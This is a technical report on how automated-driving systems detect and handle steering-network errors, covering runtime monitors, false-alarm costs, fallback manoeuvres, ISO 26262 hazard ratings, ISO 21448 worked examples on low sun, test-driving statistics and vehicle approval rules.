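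A second source helps less if it tends to fail when the first does. A second program that uses the same camera image will probably lose the lane line in the same glare. LiDAR provides its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but fog scatters its beams. Radar works well in fog but does not detect paint. A detailed map with accurate positioning works in any light, but it becomes outdated when roadworks move the lanes.

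UNECE's regulation requires a car with such a driving system to also have a lane-departure warning or prevention system, which in principle provides a second check. But the regulation also lets the driving system suppress steering interventions by emergency systems while it is active, where the rules for those systems permit this. The backup may therefore be unable to steer when the driving system lets the car drift.

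### SelfOracle and unfamiliar images

A monitor can also watch the conditions instead of the steering. SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana presented in 2019, was an early example. It works in five steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trains on images from normal driving.
2. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt pixels measures how unfamiliar an image is.
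3. A statistical curve, the gamma distribution, describes how large this difference usually is in normal driving.
4. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the curve gives the matching threshold.
5. During driving, the monitor averages the difference over recent frames and raises an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold.

The group tested it in 72 simulated drives with three steering networks on three tracks, at up to 30 mph. In most of the drives, darkness, rain, snow or fog gradually came and went. An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before a crash or road departure. The best-known version gave these results:

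| Intended false-alarm rate | Crashes and departures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5% |

The false-alarm figures are percentages of periods of about three seconds. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but no single setting achieved both. At the setting that predicted 77%, only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions were correct. *DeepRoad*'s check for unfamiliar images, which the group rebuilt for comparison, predicted 33% with a similar false-alarm rate.

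The alarms came early largely because of the test design. As Stocco and Calzana acknowledge, the simulated weather worsened gradually, so the images became unfamiliar long before a crash. If a car came over a hill into low sun, the images would change suddenly, without that early warning.

SelfOracle is suited to detecting a steering bias caused by lasting fog or darkness. It misses a spike because it averages over several frames, and it misses any error on an image that looks normal. The worn lane line at Mountain View, on a clear morning, might well have looked normal. SelfOracle can also raise an alarm in rain that the steering network handles well.

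### What monitors achieve in 2026

Later monitors are trained to predict the network's errors directly. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained one network to drive and another to predict when the first would differ too much from a human driver, in steering or speed, within the next two seconds. They trained the two on separate recordings because a driving network makes unrealistically few errors on images it was trained on. This approach can flag an error on a familiar-looking image. But its predictions are only weakly related to crashes, because the offline differences it learns from are too.

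Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such a monitor needs the network's internal signals. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. For VAD, a planning model, they counted a planned path as a failure if it differed from the human driver's by more than 2 m on average. A monitor that used VAD's internal signals scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal signals did not clearly improve the score.

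That comparison could be circular, since the planned path also defines the failure. So Advani and colleagues repeated it for other failures, such as contact with the road boundary, and again found no clear benefit from internal signals. An independent monitor can therefore work without access to the driving model's internals.

Their results for a network that maps lanes are less encouraging. Monitors that measured only how unusual the internal signals were, an idea close to SelfOracle's, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Monitors trained on the network's errors did better, and the best of these, which used only the network's outputs, scored 0.825. At its chosen threshold, it flagged a third of all frames. The average lane error was 0.65 m in those frames and still 0.43 m in the rest. A car could slow down in response to such a signal, but an alarm that sounds a third of the time is no use to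 a driver.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor for driving models that write out their reasoning. A language model checks whether the planned path matches the stated intention. The monitor did considerably better when the path was described relative to the lane as well as the car, mainly because it stopped mistaking ordinary bends for lane changes. The best combination reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means it found every mismatch and raised no false alarms. A small model with lane information scored 0.71, better than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 without it, at 0.61. This kind of check can catch a path that contradicts a sound intention, but if the driving model has misjudged the lane, its reasoning and its path may agree and both be wrong.

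### The price of a false alarm

An hour contains about 1,200 three-second periods, so SelfOracle's false-alarm rate of 4.6% in normal conditions would mean around 55 false alarms an hour. At the stricter setting, the rate of 0.2% would mean two or three. If a harmful steering error occurred once in 1,000 hours, the stricter setting would produce about 2,400 false alarms for each error and predict only about half of the errors.

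Drivers soon learn to ignore a warning like that, or switch the system off. Raising the threshold brings back the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards that NHTSA has asked Tesla about. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence is more promising. After a weak alarm, the car could slow down or leave more distance to the car ahead, which makes it more tolerant of steering errors. Either response does little harm if the alarm is false. Only a strong alarm would trigger a handover or a stop.

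### When handing over or stopping is the danger

A sudden handover can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If the system releases the steering in a bend, the front wheels tend to straighten, and the car leaves its lane within a second or two. UNECE's regulation therefore requires manufacturers to avoid a sudden loss of steering support when a front tyre starts to cross a line unintentionally. After a detected failure, the system must reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe.

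A planned handover takes much longer. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of a Level 3 car, drivers had eight seconds to take control after a visual and spoken request. At 108 km/h, the car travels 240 m in that time and must steer correctly all the way. A planned handover therefore helps when the system detects fog ahead, but not when its steering is already wrong.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop by itself. UNECE's regulation allows up to 18 seconds between the driver looking away and the start of this manoeuvre. If the driver's hands are off the wheel but their eyes are on the road, it allows up to 30 seconds. The manoeuvre protects against an unconscious or absent driver, but it comes far too late for a steering error that nobody has noticed. A driverless car can begin to stop as soon as its monitor raises an alarm.

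The car still needs steering while it brakes to a stop. Braking from 108 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 112 m. If the same network keeps steering with an uncorrected error of 0.1°, the car moves 3.7 m sideways over that distance, more than the width of a lane. The fallback therefore needs its own source of steering, such as a path that the car stored before the alarm or a simpler program that uses other sensors.

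Where the car stops matters as much as how it stops. In fog with 100 m of visibility, a following driver at 108 km/h would hit a car standing in the lane, because reacting for 1.5 seconds and then braking at 6 m/s² takes 120 m. Pulling onto the shoulder avoids this, but the car must find the edge of the road in the conditions that may have caused the alarm.

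## How does ISO 26262 rate the hazard?

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and a higher level means stricter rules for developing the system. A sudden swerve out of the lane at speed normally gets the highest level, ASIL D. A slow drift can get anything from B to D, depending mainly on how likely the engineers think the driver is to notice and correct it.

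Engineers rate the hazard in a hazard analysis and risk assessment at the start of development. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard on the concept phase, places this step after the definition of the system. Engineers assess the system as if it had no safeguards, so a steering limiter or a second check of the path cannot lower the rating. They design those safeguards afterwards, as strictly as the rating requires.

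### From a function to a hazard

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the procedure to a generic lane-centring system. They did the work for NHTSA at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. The system they define detects the lane, calculates a path within it, measures how far the car is from that path and requests the steering needed to return to it. Their definition excludes the steering motor, so the analysis covers a wrong steering request but not a motor that fails to carry out a correct one.

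The next step is to list how each function can deviate from its purpose. For the calculation of the steering correction, the list looks like this:

| Deviation | What the system does | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Calculates no correction | Too little steering |
| Too little | Calculates a smaller correction than the car needs | Too little steering |
| Too late | Sends the right correction after a delay | Too little steering |
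| Too much | Calculates a larger correction than the car needs | Too much steering |
| Wrong direction | Steers right when the car should go left | Too much steering |
| Not needed | Steers although the car is already on its path | Too much steering |
| Intermittent | Calculates the correction only some of the time | Either |
| Stuck | Outputs the same value wherever the car is | Either |

"Too late" comes from a second method the group used, which examines the timing of commands. The other rows come from seven guidewords. The group applied these to all 24 functions of the system and found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. A sustained bias fits "not needed" or "stuck", while an oscillation is a series of corrections that are too large.

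This procedure defines a hazard as something the whole car does, whatever the cause, so the group could reduce the 113 malfunctions to five hazards. They then combined each hazard with 48 driving situations, which differ in speed, type of road, whether pedestrians are present and whether the driver is manoeuvring. Weather and light are not among these variables.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

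Engineers rate each combination of hazard and situation on three scales. Severity (S) is how badly a resulting crash would injure people. Exposure (E) is how often the car is in that situation. Controllability (C) is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm once the hazard has occurred.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
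| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low | Simple: at least 99% avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of driving time | Normal: 90–99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium: 1–10% of driving time | Difficult or impossible: under 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | High: over 10% of driving time | – |

The percentages are guide values. Engineers can also rate exposure by how often a situation occurs, and one that occurs on almost every trip is E4. For severity, one accepted method uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (the most severe). A crash is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6, so a crash can be S3 even if death is unlikely.

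The three classes together determine the ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut: add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. The full table follows the same rule:

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 with E4 | B | C | D |
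| S3 with E3, or S2 with E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 with E2, S2 with E3, or S1 with E4 | QM | A | B |
| S3 with E1, S2 with E2, or S1 with E3 | QM | QM | A |
| All lower combinations | QM | QM | QM |

QM stands for quality management and means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. A hazard that can kill may still be rated QM if the situation is rare and most drivers could avoid the harm.

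Moving one class up or down on any scale changes the result by one letter, except at the bottom of the table. Neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability differ by roughly a factor of ten, so a one-class difference is a large disagreement about the facts. Such disagreements arise easily when nobody has measured exposure or controllability.

### Three worked cases

These ratings are for a supervised car with an attentive driver:

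| Case | S | E | C | ASIL | After one changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve towards oncoming traffic, two-lane road, 90 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | D | C with E3 |
| Slow drift on a motorway, 108 km/h | 3 | 4 | 2 | C | B with C1, D with C3 |
| Small deviation at walking pace | 1 | 4 | 1 | QM | A with S2, B with C3 |

**The swerve.** A head-on collision at this speed is often fatal, and many drivers spend more than a tenth of their time on roads without a central barrier. A 1° error at the road wheels takes the example car from the lane centre to the line in 0.6 seconds, which is too short for most drivers to react. Exposure is the easiest of the three ratings to dispute. Counting only the moments when an oncoming car is close could justify E3, and adding a bend and a narrow lane could lower the rating to E2 and the result to ASIL B. ISO 26262 does not allow engineers to divide situations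 so finely that the rating drops inappropriately, but deciding when that has happened takes judgement.

**The drift.** A shallow scrape along a barrier may injure nobody, but the car could also hit a lorry or a bridge pier, so S3 is reasonable. Motorway driving is E4. Controllability is harder to rate. An error of 0.1° takes the car to the line in 1.6 seconds. The model from the Leeds simulator study gives a success rate of 98.7% for drivers who expect a failure, which points to C2, but under 25% for unprepared drivers, which suggests C3. Many lane departures harm nobody, which is an argument for C1. The drift could therefore reasonably be rated ASIL B, C or D.

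At a walking pace of 5 km/h, a 1° error takes about 11 seconds to bring the car to the line, and the driver only has to brake. The likely harm is a dented door or a bruised leg. Nearly every trip includes some driving at this speed, so exposure is E4. If the engineers think a wheel could run over somebody's foot, severity S2 and ASIL A are more appropriate.

### What the Volpe assessment concluded

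Becker and colleagues gave each hazard the highest ASIL it reached in any of the 48 situations:

| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an attentive driver | Level 2 with an inattentive driver, and Levels 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| The system switches off without warning | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D, if a person can take over |
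| The system interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), a separate volume of appendices, lists the ratings for individual situations. On a motorway at 100–130 km/h, too little and too much steering are both rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. They differ only in controllability, which is C1 for too little steering (ASIL B) and C3 for too much (ASIL D).

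This makes a sustained bias hard to rate. The group defines too much steering as the system actively causing the car to leave its lane. A network that steers 0.1° to the left on a straight road fits that definition and is rated D, although the driver feels only a gentle drift. In a right-hand bend, the same error counts as too little steering and is rated B. Yet too little steering can be more urgent, for example when a car goes straight on in a fast bend. It would make more sense to rate controllability by the time left before the car crosses the line than by whether it steered too much or too little.

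On undivided main roads, the assessment rates too much steering D at 40–100 km/h but only C at 100–130 km/h. The faster swerve is no safer for the people in the car, but it gets a lower rating because people drive that fast on such roads less often.

Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 twice because drivers may stop paying attention even when the manual tells them not to. They cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a lane-departure warning, and their cars went up to about a metre over the line. Other studies they cite suggest that drivers can take around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. If a driver takes that long, a C3 rating is hard to dispute at any normal driving speed.

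A few of the detailed ratings appear to be mistakes, and several entries seem to have shifted by one row. In the low-speed part of the table for too much steering at Level 1, for example, a collision with a pedestrian is rated S1, while hitting an object beside a motorway is rated S3. This doesn't affect the final D rating, which comes from faster situations, but individual rows are worth checking before they are copied.

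### Newer assessments

The Volpe Center later applied the same method to automated buses. According to a Federal Transit Administration summary, FTA (2020), the systems included lane keeping and lane centring. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* reports that a 40-foot bus shares many basic hazards with other vehicles, but that transit operations add others. A car's rating therefore can't simply carry over to a bus, even if both use the same steering software.

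Companies seldom publish their own ratings, but *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial projects. All of them concern unintended drive force, so they include no steering ratings to compare with Volpe's. They do give some idea of how often engineers agree. Two engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Engineers would probably agree less often on new cases, because these reviewers started from ratings that earlier workshops had produced.

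Wu and colleagues also had nine language models rate the cases. They scored the models by macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones and is 1 for a perfect result. The best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure, 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the final ASIL. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, they gave QM to 41% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C, up from 15% without it. These mistakes are dangerous because they underrate the hazard. Newer models may do better.

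### From a safety goal to degrees and seconds

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that engineers write a safety goal for every hazardous event not rated QM. In the Volpe assessment, the goal for too much steering is to prevent a correction so large that the car leaves its lane. The assessment does not quantify this goal, and one of its requirements is that the system calculate each correction within "TBD seconds".

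A developer has to fill in those numbers for a particular car. The standard's term for the available time is the fault-tolerant time interval: the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safeguard acts. For the example car in a 3.5 m lane, the calculation has four steps:

1. The car has 0.668 m on each side. Subtracting 0.15 m for ordinary wandering leaves 0.518 m.
2. By the offset formula, an error of d radians moves the car at²/2 sideways in t seconds, where a = v²d/L.
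3. A firm correction of 3 m/s² in the opposite direction stops the drift, but the car moves another (at)²/6 before it does.
4. The two distances together must not exceed 0.518 m.

Solving for t gives the longest time that an error may last before the correction takes effect:

t = √(1.036 / (a(1 + a/3)))

| Error at the road wheels | At 50 km/h | At 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03° | 5.5 s | 2.5 s |
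| 0.1° | 3.0 s | 1.3 s |
| 0.3° | 1.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 1° | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |

The steering motor needs part of this time. If it needs 0.2 seconds, then at 108 km/h a monitor has about half a second to detect a 0.3° error, but less than a tenth of a second, or about two camera images, to detect a 1° error. That is too short for most monitors, so the developer also has to limit how large a wrong command can become and how quickly it can grow.

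Very small errors are hard to detect. At 108 km/h, an error of even 0.03° at the road wheels can be tolerated for only 2.5 seconds. With a steering ratio of 16, that is half a degree at the steering wheel, and the car has no exact record of the correct angle to compare it with. Limiting how far the car strays from its path is more practical. If the car is centred at first and starts to correct whenever it is more than 0.2 m from its path, it can stay in its lane at 108 km/h with errors of up to 0.3°, including the motor's delay. But ordinary wandering reaches 0.15 m, so a threshold of 0.2 m would probably trigger many unnecessary corrections.

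The finished safety goal would therefore include a limit on the command, a limit on position and a reaction time, each for a range of speeds. All three would be rated ASIL D at first, because safety requirements inherit the ASIL of their goal (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017).

### When fog is both the cause and the setting

ISO 26262 defines exposure in terms of situations that are hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode". This works well when the failure and the situation coincide by chance. Wu and colleagues list weather and visibility as part of the setting in the cases they collected, which is reasonable because fog hardly makes an unintended drive force more likely. But fog can make a camera-based network steer wrongly.

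Suppose a car spends 0.5% of its time in fog. Its network makes a dangerous steering error once in 100,000 hours in clear air and once in 100 hours in fog. Over a million hours, it makes about 10 errors in clear air and 50 in fog, so 83% of the errors happen in fog.

An engineer who treats "driving in fog" as an ordinary situation would rate it E2, because it takes up less than 1% of driving time. With S3 and C3, a swerve in fog gets ASIL B, two levels below the same swerve in clear air. This rating is misleading because most of the swerves happen in fog. One remedy is to rate exposure for the moments when the error occurs. If fog causes the error, the car is always in fog at those moments, so exposure is E4 and the swerve gets ASIL D. The rarity of fog then affects only the estimate of how often the error occurs.

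Controllability also changes with the weather, so a hazard rated C2 in clear-weather tests may be C3 in fog. Rating the scales separately makes it easy to miss that the exposure and controllability ratings can both be too low for the same reason.

ISO 26262 does not cover this error if every part of the system works as designed, so Becker and colleagues exclude perception failures and poor lighting from their assessment. ISO 21448 covers such cases, and *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) examined them for a Level 3 system. But *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so engineers who use ISO 26262's exposure classes for these cases may run into the same problem.

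### When there is no driver

Becker and colleagues rate controllability as C3 for all Level 4 and 5 cars, because such a car may have no steering wheel and no rule obliged manufacturers to include a backup that could take over the steering. This raises the hazard rating most at low speed. Below 40 km/h, too little steering is rated between QM and B at Level 1 when the driver is not manoeuvring, and between B and D at Level 4. The walking-pace example also rises from QM to B.

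The appendices are inconsistent about this. At Level 4, they still rate too little steering as C0 whenever "the driver" is changing lanes or otherwise manoeuvring. That rating makes sense if a person is already steering, but not in a driverless car.

In the edition of ISO 26262 that Becker and colleagues quote, controllability depends on the reactions of "the persons involved", which includes pedestrians and others near the car as well as the driver. If a pedestrian can easily step away from a slow car, the hazard might therefore get a lower controllability class than C3. When a car swerves at 90 km/h, nobody outside it has enough time to react.

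In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose rating a car's "transferability", which is its ability to pass control to a fallback system and reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval. The classes run from T0 (best) to T3 (worst) and depend on a cautious estimate of how often the fallback succeeds in stated conditions. They also compare the class expected from the design with the class supported by tests. For example, a fallback might be T1 by design but T3 when tested in sun glare, because it uses the same camera as the main system. With a gap of two classes, the developer would have to change the design or keep the car out of glare.

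That comparison would be useful for steering networks. Using transferability to lower the ASIL would be harder to justify, since the fallback is a safeguard and the rating is supposed to ignore safeguards. Otherwise, having a good fallback could let engineers build that fallback less strictly. Shinde and colleagues present their measures as a supplement to the standard, and the measures seem better suited to showing that a car meets an ASIL D goal than to lowering the rating.

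There are few published assessments of cars that drive without supervision. An early one, *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017), assesses a Level 4 vehicle that protects roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder.

A car without a driver also has to keep steering after a fault. The only design Becker and colleagues list as generally suitable for Levels 4 and 5 is duplicate parts of the same type, such as several identical cameras. Designs that mix cameras and LiDAR need more analysis because comparing their data is complicated. Preferring identical parts is sensible for electronic faults, which rarely affect two cameras at once. But in fog, identical cameras lose the same lane line at the same time, so the mixed design is probably safer.

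### Why an ASIL is not a crash probability

The number of harmful crashes per hour depends on three things:

harmful crashes per hour = steering errors per hour × share in a dangerous situation × share that nobody controls

Exposure roughly estimates the share of steering errors that happen in a dangerous situation, and controllability the share of those that nobody controls. The ASIL does not include how often steering errors occur, because engineers assign it before they have built the system. The hazard is therefore ASIL D both for a car that swerves once in 1,000 hours and for one that swerves once in 10 million hours. If the two shares are 30% and 50%, the first car has a harmful crash about every 6,700 hours and the second about every 67 million hours.

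At ASIL D, developers must make such errors very rare and use strict methods to do so. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the standard recommends or requires different design and safety analysis methods depending on the level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example of handling software errors. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions). At ASIL D, developers also need independent parallel redundancy.

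Developers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two parts if they can show that the parts are independent. A steering network could then have a lower ASIL than the conventional program that checks its output. This is attractive because many of the standard's software methods are meant for code that a person can read and review, and a network's weights can't be read that way.

ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, such as a failed chip or a broken connection. At ASIL D, these failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. The target doesn't cover wrong outputs from a network running on working hardware, so a car can meet it even if its network steers towards the verge whenever the sun is low.

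## How do standards treat a wrong angle when nothing has broken?

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, so it applies when a steering network outputs a wrong angle because of fog or low sun. The developer has to find the conditions that cause wrong steering, decide how much risk is acceptable, and collect evidence that the car stays below that limit. Approval rules set some fixed limits on steering, but for poor visibility they rely heavily on the manufacturer's own documents.

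### Why ISO 26262 fits badly

A broken camera and a foggy image can lead to the same wrong angle, but ISO 26262 is much more useful against the broken camera. Engineers can list the ways a camera, cable or memory chip fails, estimate how often each failure happens, and add a check that detects it. In fog there is no such failure to detect, because the camera delivers an accurate picture of a foggy road, the processor calculates correctly, and the weights are the ones that training produced. A second computer running the same network would produce the same wrong angle.

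The weakness is in what the network learned, so reviewing the code doesn't reveal it. Ghalan and colleagues note that ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements to components whose failures people can list, and that it needs adapting for machine learning.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can overlap. A bug that swaps left and right in the training labels is an ordinary development error, which ISO 26262's methods are meant to prevent. A shortage of foggy training images falls under ISO 21448. Engineers could reasonably apply either standard to careless labelling.

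### The terms of ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its goal, abbreviated SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These can be in the specification or in the performance. A specification that says "works in daylight" is insufficient if nobody considered the sun directly ahead. If the specification includes low sun but the network steers 0.3° to the left in those conditions, the performance is insufficient.

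The standard applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It leaves out cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers, but includes misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver looking at a phone. The first edition, from June 2022, is still current, although ISO has marked it for revision.

A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into wrong behaviour. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from an association for automotive testing standards, explains that developers look for critical triggering conditions first, then use them to improve the design and plan the tests. ISO (2022) sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which for a steering network might look like this:

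| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Clear day, fresh lane markings | Low sun ahead, once engineers have found the problem |
| **Unknown** | An untested shadow that has no effect | Tar seams that shine like lane lines, before anyone has noticed |

Engineers reduce the known hazardous area by changing the design and testing the result. They search the unknown hazardous area with varied driving, simulation and reports from cars already on the road. A longer list of known hazards can therefore be a good sign, because the added hazards existed before engineers found them.

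Two more terms connect the search to a decision. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk the developer will accept, such as a maximum number of injury crashes per hour. The validation target is the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion, such as a number of test hours without a lane departure.

### A worked case: low sun on a city street

Suppose an end-to-end driving model steers a driverless taxi through a city at 50 km/h, and on some evenings the taxi drifts left on westbound streets. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to show the method.

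The engineers first identify the trigger by comparing the model's steering on the recorded images with its steering in the same places at noon. They find a sustained bias of about 0.3° at the road wheels when the sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the driving direction. That error takes the example car from the lane centre to the line in 2.0 seconds. Calling the trigger "low sun" would be too vague, because the road can also be in shade when the sun is low, and that might need a different remedy.

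Next, they estimate how often the taxi meets the trigger:

- The sun is up but below 15° for 20% of driving time.
- The street points within 25° of the sun for 14% of that time (50 of 360 degrees).
- The sky is clear for 40% of what remains.
- No building or tree hides the sun for half of what then remains.

Multiplying these gives 0.56% of driving time, or one hour in 180. The estimate treats street direction as random. Someone who commutes east every morning and west every evening would face the sun far more often, so the average could be misleading for private cars.

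The developer then sets the acceptance criterion, here one injury crash from low sun per 10 million hours of driving. That may look strict, but a car could have a hundred triggering conditions, and with the same allowance for each, the total would be one injury crash per 100,000 hours. If one lane departure in 50 injures somebody, the highest acceptable rate of departures per hour of low-sun driving is:

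r = 0.0000001 / (0.0056 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0009

That is one departure in about 1,100 hours of low-sun driving. If the taxi now leaves its lane once every 10 such hours, the rate has to fall by a factor of about 110.

### Which change to make

The obvious remedy is to retrain the network on low-sun images. Both the simulated tests and the Passat experiment suggest that this helps, although one simulated car passed in low sun with no margin. Retraining also changes the weights the network uses in every other condition, so the developer has to repeat tests that the old network passed.

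A second sensor, unaffected by low sun, could check the car's position against the kerb or a detailed map. If it catches 95% of the departures in time, the rate falls by a factor of 20, and retraining has to cut it by a further factor of about six.

The developer can also restrict the operational design domain. The sun's position is easy to calculate from the date, time and place, so the taxi can plan routes that avoid driving towards it. If the taxi ignores clouds and shade, it has to avoid the sun for about 2.8% of its driving time, or 20 minutes in a 12-hour day. Where the taxi can't avoid driving towards the sun, it can slow down. At 30 km/h, the same bias takes 3.3 seconds to bring the taxi to the line.

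Starting with the restriction seems best for a taxi fleet, because it reduces the risk before anyone has shown that a new network works. The developer can then retrain the network, add the position check and lift the restriction once the evidence is good enough. A private owner who drives home into the sunset would find the restriction much more annoying, and the car would have to hand over control before turning into the glare.

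### How much driving is enough?

If departures happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). A test without departures supports a rate below r at 95% confidence if a car with exactly that rate would get through only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

For r = 0.0009, the taxi needs about 3,300 hours of low-sun driving without leaving its lane. Twenty taxis that each get two suitable hours a day would take 83 clear days. Without knowledge of the trigger, the test would be far longer:

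| What the test counts | Where the taxis drive | Hours needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes from low sun | Ordinary traffic | 30 million |
| Lane departures in low sun | Ordinary traffic | 600,000 |
| Lane departures in low sun | Only towards low sun | 3,300 |

Most of the reduction in test driving depends on the two assumed shares, one for injuries and one for exposure. If 1 departure in 5 injures somebody instead of 1 in 50, the taxis need 33,000 hours of low-sun driving. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in the test, not for errors in either assumption.

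The 3/r rule itself depends on four assumptions:

- **The rate is constant and the events are independent.** The Passat's camera failures clustered at five places on one street. If low-sun failures also cluster, 3,300 hours on the same ten streets reveal little about the rest of the city.
- **The test resembles later use.** It needs the same mix of streets, seasons, speeds and dirty windscreens.
- **The software stays the same.** After retraining, the developer has to start counting again or argue convincingly that the old hours still apply.
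- **The test records every event.** If a safety driver takes over just before the taxi would have left its lane, that counts as a departure.

A taxi that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the permitted departure rate has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to pass reliably therefore needs a car far better than the limit requires. A test planned from the start to allow one departure needs about 4.7/r hours, or 5,300 in this case. Extending a failed test until it passes would weaken the result.

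For fatal accidents, the distances become impractical. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, where showing an improvement at 5% significance would take about 6.62 billion km. The 3/r rule gives about 2 billion km if no fatal accident happens. The larger figure probably allows for a few. Over 6.62 billion km, ordinary cars would have ten fatal accidents on average, and four or fewer only about 3% of the time.

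### What the newer standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary form of standard.) It makes the training data part of the safety work. The developer specifies what the data must contain, looks for gaps and wrong labels, and considers how each could lead to an unsafe output. For the taxi, the data would have to include scenes with low sun in several seasons and on streets with different kinds of lane edge.

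It also calls for safety requirements on the AI component itself, which engineers can check without interpreting its weights. For the taxi, one requirement could be that a steering error of 0.3° at 50 km/h must never last longer than 1.7 seconds, the limit calculated earlier for the example car. Different types of error need different requirements, because this one would not limit a brief spike and a limit on single frames would not stop a slow bias.

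UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, concerns the autonomous product as a whole. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a crash rate or a set of road tests. The taxi's safety case would have to argue at least these points:

- The engineers have identified the range of sun angles that causes the bias.
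- The estimate of one hour in 180 holds for the streets the taxi uses.
- The changes reduce departures enough without making other conditions worse.
- If the estimate or the remedy turns out to be wrong, the operator will notice it in the fleet's data.

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity for the complete driving system, so the low-sun work would be one part of a larger plan.

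### What approval rules demand

The standards above are largely voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Approval rules decide whether a manufacturer may sell a car with a given system. In early December 2026, the main ones stand as follows:

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 driver assistance | In force since 2024 |
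| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems, as a basis for national rules | Adopted in June 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of cars with automated driving systems | Not yet in force |
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 driver assistance in China | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Levels 3 and 4 in China | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

Under Regulation 157, the car must not cross a lane marking unintentionally while the system is driving. The system must also detect weather that shortens its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

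Under Regulation 171 (available on EUR-Lex), the driver must supervise the system and correct any slow bias that stays within the steering limits.

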